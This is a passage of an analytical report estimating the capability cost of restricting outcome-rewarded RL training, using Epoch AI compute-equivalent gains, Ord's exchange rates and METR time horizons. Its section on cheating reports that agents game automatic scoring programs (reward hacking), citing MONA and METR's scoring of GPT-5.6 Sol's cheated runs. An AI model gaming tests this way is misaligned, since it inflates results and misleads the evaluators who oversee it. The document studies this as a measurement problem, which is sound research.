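Using its own fitted curves, Epoch AI estimated a gain of roughly 9x on GPQA Diamond for o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning effort. It repeated the calculation on the hardest MATH problems and on OTIS Mock AIME, an imitation of the AIME competition. It compared o1-preview, o1-medium, o1-high and o3-high with GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates range from 1x to 100x, centered around 10x. Epoch AI considers this plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, at least on these benchmarks.

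A model's gain can vary a good deal between tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking, had a gain four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI could not estimate gains for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok because it had too few data points, for Gemini because it had no compute figures, or for Llama because the family had no clear reasoning model.

All of these models are now at least a year old, and nobody appears to have published the same calculation for a newer pair. More recent estimates measure software progress as a whole. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year among models released between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates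 a rate of around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, the first reasoning models' tenfold gain equals about a year of software progress.

Neither estimate isolates outcome-rewarded training. Both include the effects of better data, and much of the fall in compute may come from distillation. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability using 3% of the original training compute. In the same article, Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

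A gain measured at one scale may not hold at another. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) assumes that an innovation is worth the same factor of compute at every scale, but in a 2025 experiment the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain from reasoning training grows with scale in the same way, the 10x figure is too low for models pretrained on more compute than GPT-4o.

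### Better training or longer thinking

Part of a reasoning model's gain comes from spending more tokens on each question, as with R1-Zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough estimate of that part because users can switch its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI compared the model's gains with extended thinking on and off, and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because such gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2x from each.

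This split attributes too much of the improvement to training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by plotting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets against the logarithm of the tokens used. The scores fell close to a straight line, which he extended down to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token count. The distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score up to that line is the gain at equal tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from letting the newer model write more.

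| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, but Ord reports that even with S-shaped curves, the gain at equal tokens was substantially smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

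Ord concludes that most of the benefit comes from inference scaling, the extra computation per question, which the company pays for each time somebody uses the model. This does not mean a restricted developer would keep most of the benefit, because Ord also says that RL taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. OpenAI's scores show that a chat model gains little from extra tokens without such training. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, while o1 solved 74.4% with one attempt. The vote closed only about a sixteenth of the gap, though a good checker would get more out of the same tokens.

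The loss under a ban depends mostly on whether a developer can teach long reasoning without outcome rewards. For this pair of models, the loss on the hardest MATH problems would be about 6 points if it can, and could be the full 34 if it cannot. DeepSeek's distillation experiment does not show whether that is possible, because the teacher model was itself trained with outcome rewards, and nobody appears to have tried imitation at scale with long reasoning written only by people.

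### Reading exchange rates off OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's o1 announcement also included two charts of AIME accuracy, one plotted against training compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and they had no numbers in the original version. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used the slopes to estimate how much inference a given amount of RL can replace.

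Each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. RL therefore needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord's rule of thumb is that 10x more RL compute gives the same gain as 3x more inference, and 10,000x more RL gives the same gain as 100x more inference.

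The second figure is rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 60-point rise takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300x. A chart from the launch of o3 is closer to the rule. It shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of compute, the first three covered by o1 and the last by o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point rise would take about 7,400x.

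The presenters did not explain the o3 chart's horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it probably shows compute for reasoning training alone. The first version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely for a model with so little total training. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with very little pretraining.

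Ord checked his rule against charts that compare successive models at different token counts. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, which fits the rule because o3 had ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute. Ord infers from the pattern he is testing that it rose tenfold again, so only the comparison of o1 and o3 tests the rule.

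He then connects the rule to pretraining through two earlier studies, one of them on board games, which estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Combined with his rule, this makes a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute equivalent to about a millionfold increase in RL compute, so each tenfold increase in pretraining would equal about a thousandfold increase in RL.

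If returns to both pretraining and RL compute are logarithmic, these rates imply that the best split of a fixed budget gives RL a quarter of it. That is close to the 20% to 28% that Shen and colleagues calculated for chess models. Yet xAI's chart shows that about half of Grok 4's training compute went to RL, and Cursor devotes more than half to it. These companies may be using too much compute on RL, or they may have run short of good text for pretraining. RL may also add abilities that Ord's rates leave out.

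### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that adding inference often looks more efficient than adding RL on tasks a model can already solve with more inference, but it adds that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. An exchange rate cannot be defined for those tasks, because without RL the model scores zero however long it thinks.

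Shen and colleagues found both patterns in chess models whose full training history is known. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes led the models to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. If frontier models behave the same way, Ord's rates describe their easier tasks, and removing RL would lower their performance more on the hardest ones.

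The reply also questions the rates themselves, since they rest on a few data points and on charts with the numbers removed. Ord partly answers the second objection. His paper reproduces a version of the o1 chart, published by OpenAI in 2025, that marks relative compute on the axis and confirms the hundredfold range. The absolute amounts of compute are still missing, as are OpenAI's RL curves for anything other than AIME.

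Its strongest objection is that RL algorithms have probably improved since o1 and o3. In one scaling study, performance rose with compute more than twice as steeply under a newer recipe as under GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, although the study used far less compute than OpenAI does. RL was also a small part of OpenAI's training costs at the time, so the company had little reason to use it efficiently. If the slope has since doubled at the frontier, 10x more RL compute now improves performance as much as 10x more inference compute, and Ord's rates understate how much capability a ban would remove.

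Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs do not last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed capability generally falls 5x to 10x per year.

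The falling cost of running models would help a restricted developer whose models need more tokens per task. A model that cost 30 times as much to run would reach today's price after one and a half to two years. But part of the fall comes from distilling new outcome-trained models, and an industry-wide ban would stop that. Cheaper chips and more efficient software would still bring costs down, though probably more slowly.

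### Guessing the base model

Every estimate above assumes the two models in a pair share a base model. OpenAI does not say which base its models use. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the two clues that outsiders rely on. A base model has a fixed knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so a reasoning model with a different cutoff very probably has a different base. Larger models cost more to run, so similar prices suggest similar sizes.

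Epoch AI considers o3 its most doubtful case, because OpenAI may have built it on GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o. If so, o3's measured gain includes any improvement from GPT-4.1's base. Kourabi and Patel disagree, stating that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. They give no evidence for this in the public part of their article, but The Next Web's later report *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* fits their account, since it implies that the earlier GPT-5 models had no fully retrained base.

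If Kourabi and Patel are right, the step from GPT-4o to the last GPT-5 model before GPT-5.5 is a much bigger experiment than the one Epoch AI measured. Someone could calculate its CEG, but that would still not isolate the effect of RL. They also report that OpenAI saves the attempts its models make in training environments and uses them in "mid-training", further training on selected data between pretraining and post-training. Two models could therefore share an original base and still have trained on quite different data, some of it produced by outcome-rewarded training.

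Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have different base models. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests a common base but doesn't establish it. Ord points out that if the newer model had a better base, the gain from RL at equal tokens would be even smaller than he estimates. This is another reason to think the Claude estimates overstate the capability cost of restricting outcome-rewarded training.

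### Fine-tuning, distillation and easy grading

The CEG includes gains from fine-tuning as well as RL. A ban on outcome-rewarded RL would still allow fine-tuning, at least on examples written by people, so the CEG overstates the gain the ban would remove. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the gain came from fine-tuning, or whether earlier outcome-trained models wrote the examples.

The older model in a pair may also have benefited from some of the training a rule would forbid. Epoch AI declined to estimate a gain for DeepSeek partly because DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, had learned from an earlier version of R1 through distillation, so comparing the two would understate the gain. GPT-4o may have the same problem to a lesser degree. If OpenAI rewarded it for correct answers or working code during post-training, the measured gain leaves out the effect of that training.

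The choice of benchmarks, by contrast, biases the estimated gain upward. Epoch AI used GPQA, MATH and Mock AIME because they had the most data, but all three have answers that a computer can check, and RL works best on tasks of that kind. Among all the benchmarks in its database with results for both models of a pair, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed gains of more than 5 points. Reasoning models did barely better on a creative-writing test and on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, although they strongly preferred it for coding, data analysis and mathematics.

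Reasoning models also do well on some tasks whose answers are hard to check. On AidanBench, which scores open-ended answers for creativity, several of them outperformed GPT-4.5, a model that probably used more training compute and had a reputation for good writing. But a benchmark of ordinary office work would probably give a lower compute-equivalent gain (CEG) than Mock AIME does.

The measured gain depends as much on the number of attempts allowed as on the subject. Epoch AI's comparison uses ordinary benchmark accuracy, but in Shen and colleagues' larger chess models, RL barely changed pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. A CEG calculated from pass@16 would therefore be about 1 for those models.

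### Does the figure bound the tax?

Treat 10x as an estimate of m. Whether it is too high or too low depends on the rule and on the work.

| Rule | Short questions with checkable answers, models of 2024–25 | Long tasks, current frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on outcome-rewarded RL | Upper bound, with conditions | Neither |
| Cap on the optimisation horizon | Upper bound, probably very loose | Neither |
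| Approval rewards only | Upper bound, probably loose | Neither |

For a ban, the comparison assumes that the restricted developer spends its freed budget only on pretraining a bigger GPT-4o. A real developer would also fine-tune on human reasoning and use whatever process rewards the rule allowed, so it would need less than ten times the budget. The bound holds only if the two models share a base, GPT-4o gained little from outcome rewards, and the fitted curve is about right. Because the estimates range from 1x to 100x, a bound on one test may fail on another.

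A horizon cap measured in hours of work would still allow outcome rewards for answering a science question, so it would barely lower scores on these tests. A cap measured in reasoning steps could be much stricter, because o1 may take many steps before its answer. With approval rewards, the overseer has to judge the steps of a mathematical argument. This was fairly easy in the DeepMind experiment on grade-school problems, so the capability loss in mathematics would probably be much smaller than under a full ban.

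The 10x figure is out of date for today's models because developers now use far more RL. Ord's rates give a rough idea of how much that matters. Suppose RL used 1% of pretraining compute in o1, the share he uses as an illustration, and now uses as much as pretraining does. That hundredfold increase in RL would be worth about 4.6x in pretraining, raising the CEG from 10 to about 46. Once the developer gets back the compute it would have spent on RL, m would be about 23. If better algorithms have doubled the RL slope, as Epoch AI's reply suggests they might have, m would be above 100. With budgets growing fourfold a year, the delay formula gives about 2.3 years for the first value of m and 3.4 years for the second.

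Both numbers extrapolate a rule read off an AIME chart by another two orders of magnitude, and both assume that a restricted developer could do 46 or 215 times as much pretraining. They are still more relevant than the original 10x to a restriction adopted now, but like the 10x, they are not upper bounds. Every score behind them comes from questions that a model answers in one sitting, while the strongest case for outcome rewards concerns work that takes hours or days.

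## Task-horizon benchmarks as a measure of the cost

The best-known measure of performance on longer tasks is the time horizon estimated by METR. Researchers can convert the ratio of two models' horizons into a delay without knowing how much compute either developer used. But the conversion assumes that horizons grow at the same rate under both training regimes, and the horizon estimates are least reliable for the strongest models.

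### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person, using the method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three engineers finish the hotel's booking function in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, METR counts it as a 30-minute task. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

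The AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success p as a function of the human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. Doubling the length of a task then halves the odds of success, so the model completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of 30-minute tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

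The 50% and 80% horizons can give different estimates of how much a restriction reduces capability. Suppose an unrestricted model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, while the restricted model has horizons of one hour and 30 minutes. The restriction has halved the 50% horizon and left the 80% horizon unchanged. METR finds very similar trends in both horizons for released models, but nobody has checked whether this holds for a model trained under a restriction.

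The fitted curve also doesn't show which tasks a model got worse at. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A restricted model with half of GPT-5's horizon might succeed less often on the same tasks, or it might fail completely on some that GPT-5 always solved. Repeated attempts could make up for the first kind of loss but not the second, so an evaluator would need the success rate on each task as well as the horizon.

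### From a ratio to a delay

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If d is the doubling time, and H_U and H_R are the horizons of the unrestricted and restricted models, then

delay = d × log₂(H_U / H_R).

A fourfold gap is two doublings, which is eight months at a four-month doubling time and 14 months at seven.

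This delay doesn't depend on accurate human times. METR says its times are probably too long, since its contractors know less about each task than someone who does the work regularly. If every measured time is twice the true one, both true horizons are half as long and their ratio stays the same. Even if the error grows with task length, so that the true time is, say, the square root of the measured one, the number of doublings between the models halves and the doubling time doubles, so the delay is unchanged. The calculation requires only a steady trend and the two models' positions on it.

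It also requires both regimes to improve at the same rate. Suppose their horizons start equal, and the unrestricted one then doubles every four months while the restricted one doubles every seven. After 28 months the unrestricted horizon has doubled seven times and the restricted one four times, so the unrestricted horizon is 2³, or 8, times as long.

| Months since the regimes were level | Ratio of horizons | Months since unrestricted models were at the restricted level | Months until restricted models reach today's unrestricted level |
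|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.8 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 28 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| 42 | 23 | 18 | 31.5 |

The formula gives the third column when d is the unrestricted doubling time and the fourth when d is the restricted doubling time. A restricted developer that wants to know when it will reach today's best capability needs the fourth column, which depends on a doubling time nobody has measured. In this example, using the published trend instead would understate the wait by nearly half.

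### Reasoning models and their counterparts

METR has measured several of the released pairs, though the results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes. METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at a little under ten minutes, so o1's is just over four times as long.

OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o, and on the older trend the time horizon would have doubled in that time anyway. That leaves roughly a factor of two for reasoning training, or seven months of progress at the old rate. If we assume a four-month doubling time instead, only about 1.2x remains. But the faster trend includes gains from RL, so subtracting it removes part of the effect we want to measure.

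METR also slightly changed its scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and manages its steps, for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. This change could account for some of the gap.

Each horizon also has a wide margin of error. Because METR gives the models the same tasks, an analyst could estimate the margin of error for the ratio of two models' horizons by repeatedly drawing a random sample of those tasks and recomputing the ratio. An unusually easy or badly timed task would affect both horizons, so the ratio's margin of error should be smaller than the two separate margins suggest.

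The gap in horizons between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would also be too small, because V3 was distilled from an early R1. Epoch AI left this pair out of its estimates partly for that reason. The two models otherwise look like a cleaner pair because they share a base model, and METR added both to its series in 2025, R1 in March and V3 in June.

A longer comparison suggests that o1 was not a sharp break from the trend. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. That is a tenfold rise in 21 months, compared with the eightfold rise that a seven-month doubling time would have produced. Reasoning training may have added only a little to the trend at first, or it may have kept the trend going when other sources of progress were slowing. The horizons alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

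### Why the trend sped up

The faster growth came after o1. In August 2025, eight months after o1, GPT-5 reached a horizon of about three hours, 4.5 times o1's. That is a doubling every 3.7 months. The timing is the simplest reason to credit RL with the acceleration.

The kinds of tasks that improved fastest give this some support. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI says recent RL training has not focused on that setup, but it also says it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

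Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs, which makes bigger pretraining a less likely cause. They also wrote that all major general-purpose models now used RL to improve their reasoning, so there is no comparison group. If one leading developer had kept to the older methods, the difference between its trend and the others' would be much better evidence of RL's effect.

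Several other changes happened over the same period:

- Base models improved through better data and algorithms, and later RL may have added more to a better base.
- Agents got better tools. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, including products such as Claude Code and Codex, so its series includes improvements in that software.
- Models used more tokens on each task, an effect that accounted for most of the gain in Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
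- AI systems took over more of the research that produces new models.

METR investigated the last of these for 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's finding that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share, so outsiders can't check it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

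If METR is right, separating the contributions of RL and AI assistance may be impossible, because the AI systems that help with research learned many of their skills from outcome rewards.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of the acceleration RL caused. Suppose the restricted developer loses only that part. If RL caused all of the change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time, the gap after 28 months is eightfold. If it caused half, the restricted developer's horizon doubles about every 5.1 months and the gap is 2.8x. If it caused none, this effect produces no gap. The gap could also be larger than eightfold, because the older trend might have slowed without RL.

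### Readings near the limit of the tests

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few left. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR's February 2026 progress report already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

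The estimates were noisy even below that point. Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. If GPT-5's three-hour horizon is exact and six months separate the two models, the implied doubling time ranges from about 1.3 to 8 months. At a four-month doubling time, the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans about 15 months of progress. A comparison of two such measurements could easily miss a restriction that delayed a developer by half a year.

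Saturation also makes the gap look smaller than it is. If the restricted model scores four hours and the unrestricted model scores "at least 16", the data show only that the gap is at least fourfold and the delay at least eight months. A developer could accurately report that minimum gap and still be much further behind.

Statistical method matters more as the task suite saturates. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake METR corrected in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. If it lowered the unrestricted model's horizon by 20% and did not change the restricted model's, a fourfold gap would become 3.2x, and the delay would fall from eight months to 6.7. That difference is small compared with the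 interval for Opus 4.6, but it is as large as the effect some policies would have.

### Cheating as measurement error

An agent can pass an automatically scored task by exploiting the scoring program, so part of the observed gap may come from reward hacking by the unrestricted model, as in the *MONA* experiments.

Suppose both models honestly solve half of all eight-hour tasks. The unrestricted model also passes half of the remaining tasks by cheating, so its observed success rate is 75%, or odds of three to one. If k equals 1 and cheating raises the odds of success by the same factor at every task length, its 50% horizon is 24 hours, while the restricted model's is eight. An evaluator who missed the cheating would report a threefold gap, or more than six months at a four-month doubling time, between two models with the same honest ability.

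METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalizes the scores. In Time Horizon 1.1, it also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. But cheating can still have a large effect on the result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

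For the same set of runs, counting cheated attempts as failures gives the lowest horizon and counting them as successes gives the highest. Sol's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. An honest restricted model that scored 11.3 hours would have no delay if Sol's cheated attempts counted as failures, but a delay of more than 18 months if they counted as successes. Sol's two higher figures are also far above the 16-hour limit, so neither is a sound estimate by itself.

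Counting every cheated attempt as a failure can understate the capability lost by restricting training, because the unrestricted model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. A better test would close the loophole and rerun the task to see whether the model still succeeds. If METR can't find or close the loophole, the honest horizon lies somewhere between the figure that counts cheated attempts as failures and the one that counts them as successes.

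### The bias towards checkable work

Every task in the original suite has clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the benchmark for this and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended judgement, the agent doesn't have to work with others, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on a program.

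Like the benchmarks behind the compute-equivalent gain, the time horizon probably overstates how much a restriction would reduce capability across all office work. A model trained without outcome rewards could be much worse at repairing code against a test suite but only slightly worse at planning the project, and the time horizon would measure only the first loss.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, partly with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends across domains but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar trends make it more reasonable to apply a delay estimated from software to other fields, though it may not apply where developers have done little RL.

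Companies have begun publishing results from their own staff's work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code that runs finished models. A computer can check much of the work of writing that code, so ease of checking does not fully explain where agents do well.

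Naam compares such figures with the horizons that benchmarks predict. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that agents there complete 80% of tasks lasting about 16 minutes. For Google, the figure is about nine minutes. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Experts who know a project can work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, which explains only part of the difference.

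A long benchmark horizon therefore overstates the capability a company has in practice, but a ban could still reduce that capability substantially. OpenAI's agents, which were trained with outcome rewards, improved on messy work too. Estimating the loss on real work would require having an agent trained under the ban do the same jobs for the same staff.

### METR's newer tests

METR extended its task suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and progress on checkable work remained exponential. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, says that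 models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a fourfold gap in horizon is about seven months of progress. Both accounts are second-hand, and the longer tasks do not remove the problem of cheating.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

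Using both kinds of task together would be most useful for measuring the effect of restricting outcome rewards. If a restricted model fell behind on checkable tasks but kept up on judgement tasks, the loss would be confined to what RL trains directly. If it fell behind on both, the skills learned from outcome rewards must carry over to other work. METR's public results can't distinguish these cases because they include no restricted model.

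METR has also proposed a measure based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human work, though this figure is very uncertain, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used a budget version of the same contest as one of five tasks.

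This measure helps estimate the capability loss in two ways. It counts what the agent spends, so a restricted model that needs many more tokens for the same result scores lower, while an ordinary time horizon could miss the difference. It also gives partial credit for small improvements, so it can separate two models that would both fail a pass-or-fail task. But results from one automatically scored contest are weak evidence about other research, and METR has tested few models this way.

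### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain why one benchmark is not enough: a bad model and a terrible one both score zero, and strong models soon reach the top. Their method links benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. In simplified form, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of

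1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the scores together gives every model and benchmark a place on the same scale. An evaluator could place a restricted model on that scale by running it on a handful of the benchmarks, which is much cheaper than METR's procedure.

An evaluator can translate the index into time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. If the unrestricted model scores 160 and the restricted one 150, the gap is two doublings, or eight months at a four-month doubling time. This translation has the same problems as the horizon series, because it applies a relationship found among released models to a model trained differently. An evaluator can avoid the translation by looking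 up when the best unrestricted model scored 150, but that shows only how far behind the restricted developer is today, not how long it would need to catch up.

A single index can hide the loss that matters most. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Restricting outcome-rewarded training could produce a much larger split, with a big loss in programming and almost none elsewhere, so an evaluator should report scores by subject.

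The 16-hour limit affects the ECI less than METR's series, because a harder benchmark can still distinguish between models that reach the top of an easier one. However, most widely used benchmarks consist of short tasks, so capping the optimisation horizon at several hours might barely change the index while still preventing a model from learning to manage a week-long project.
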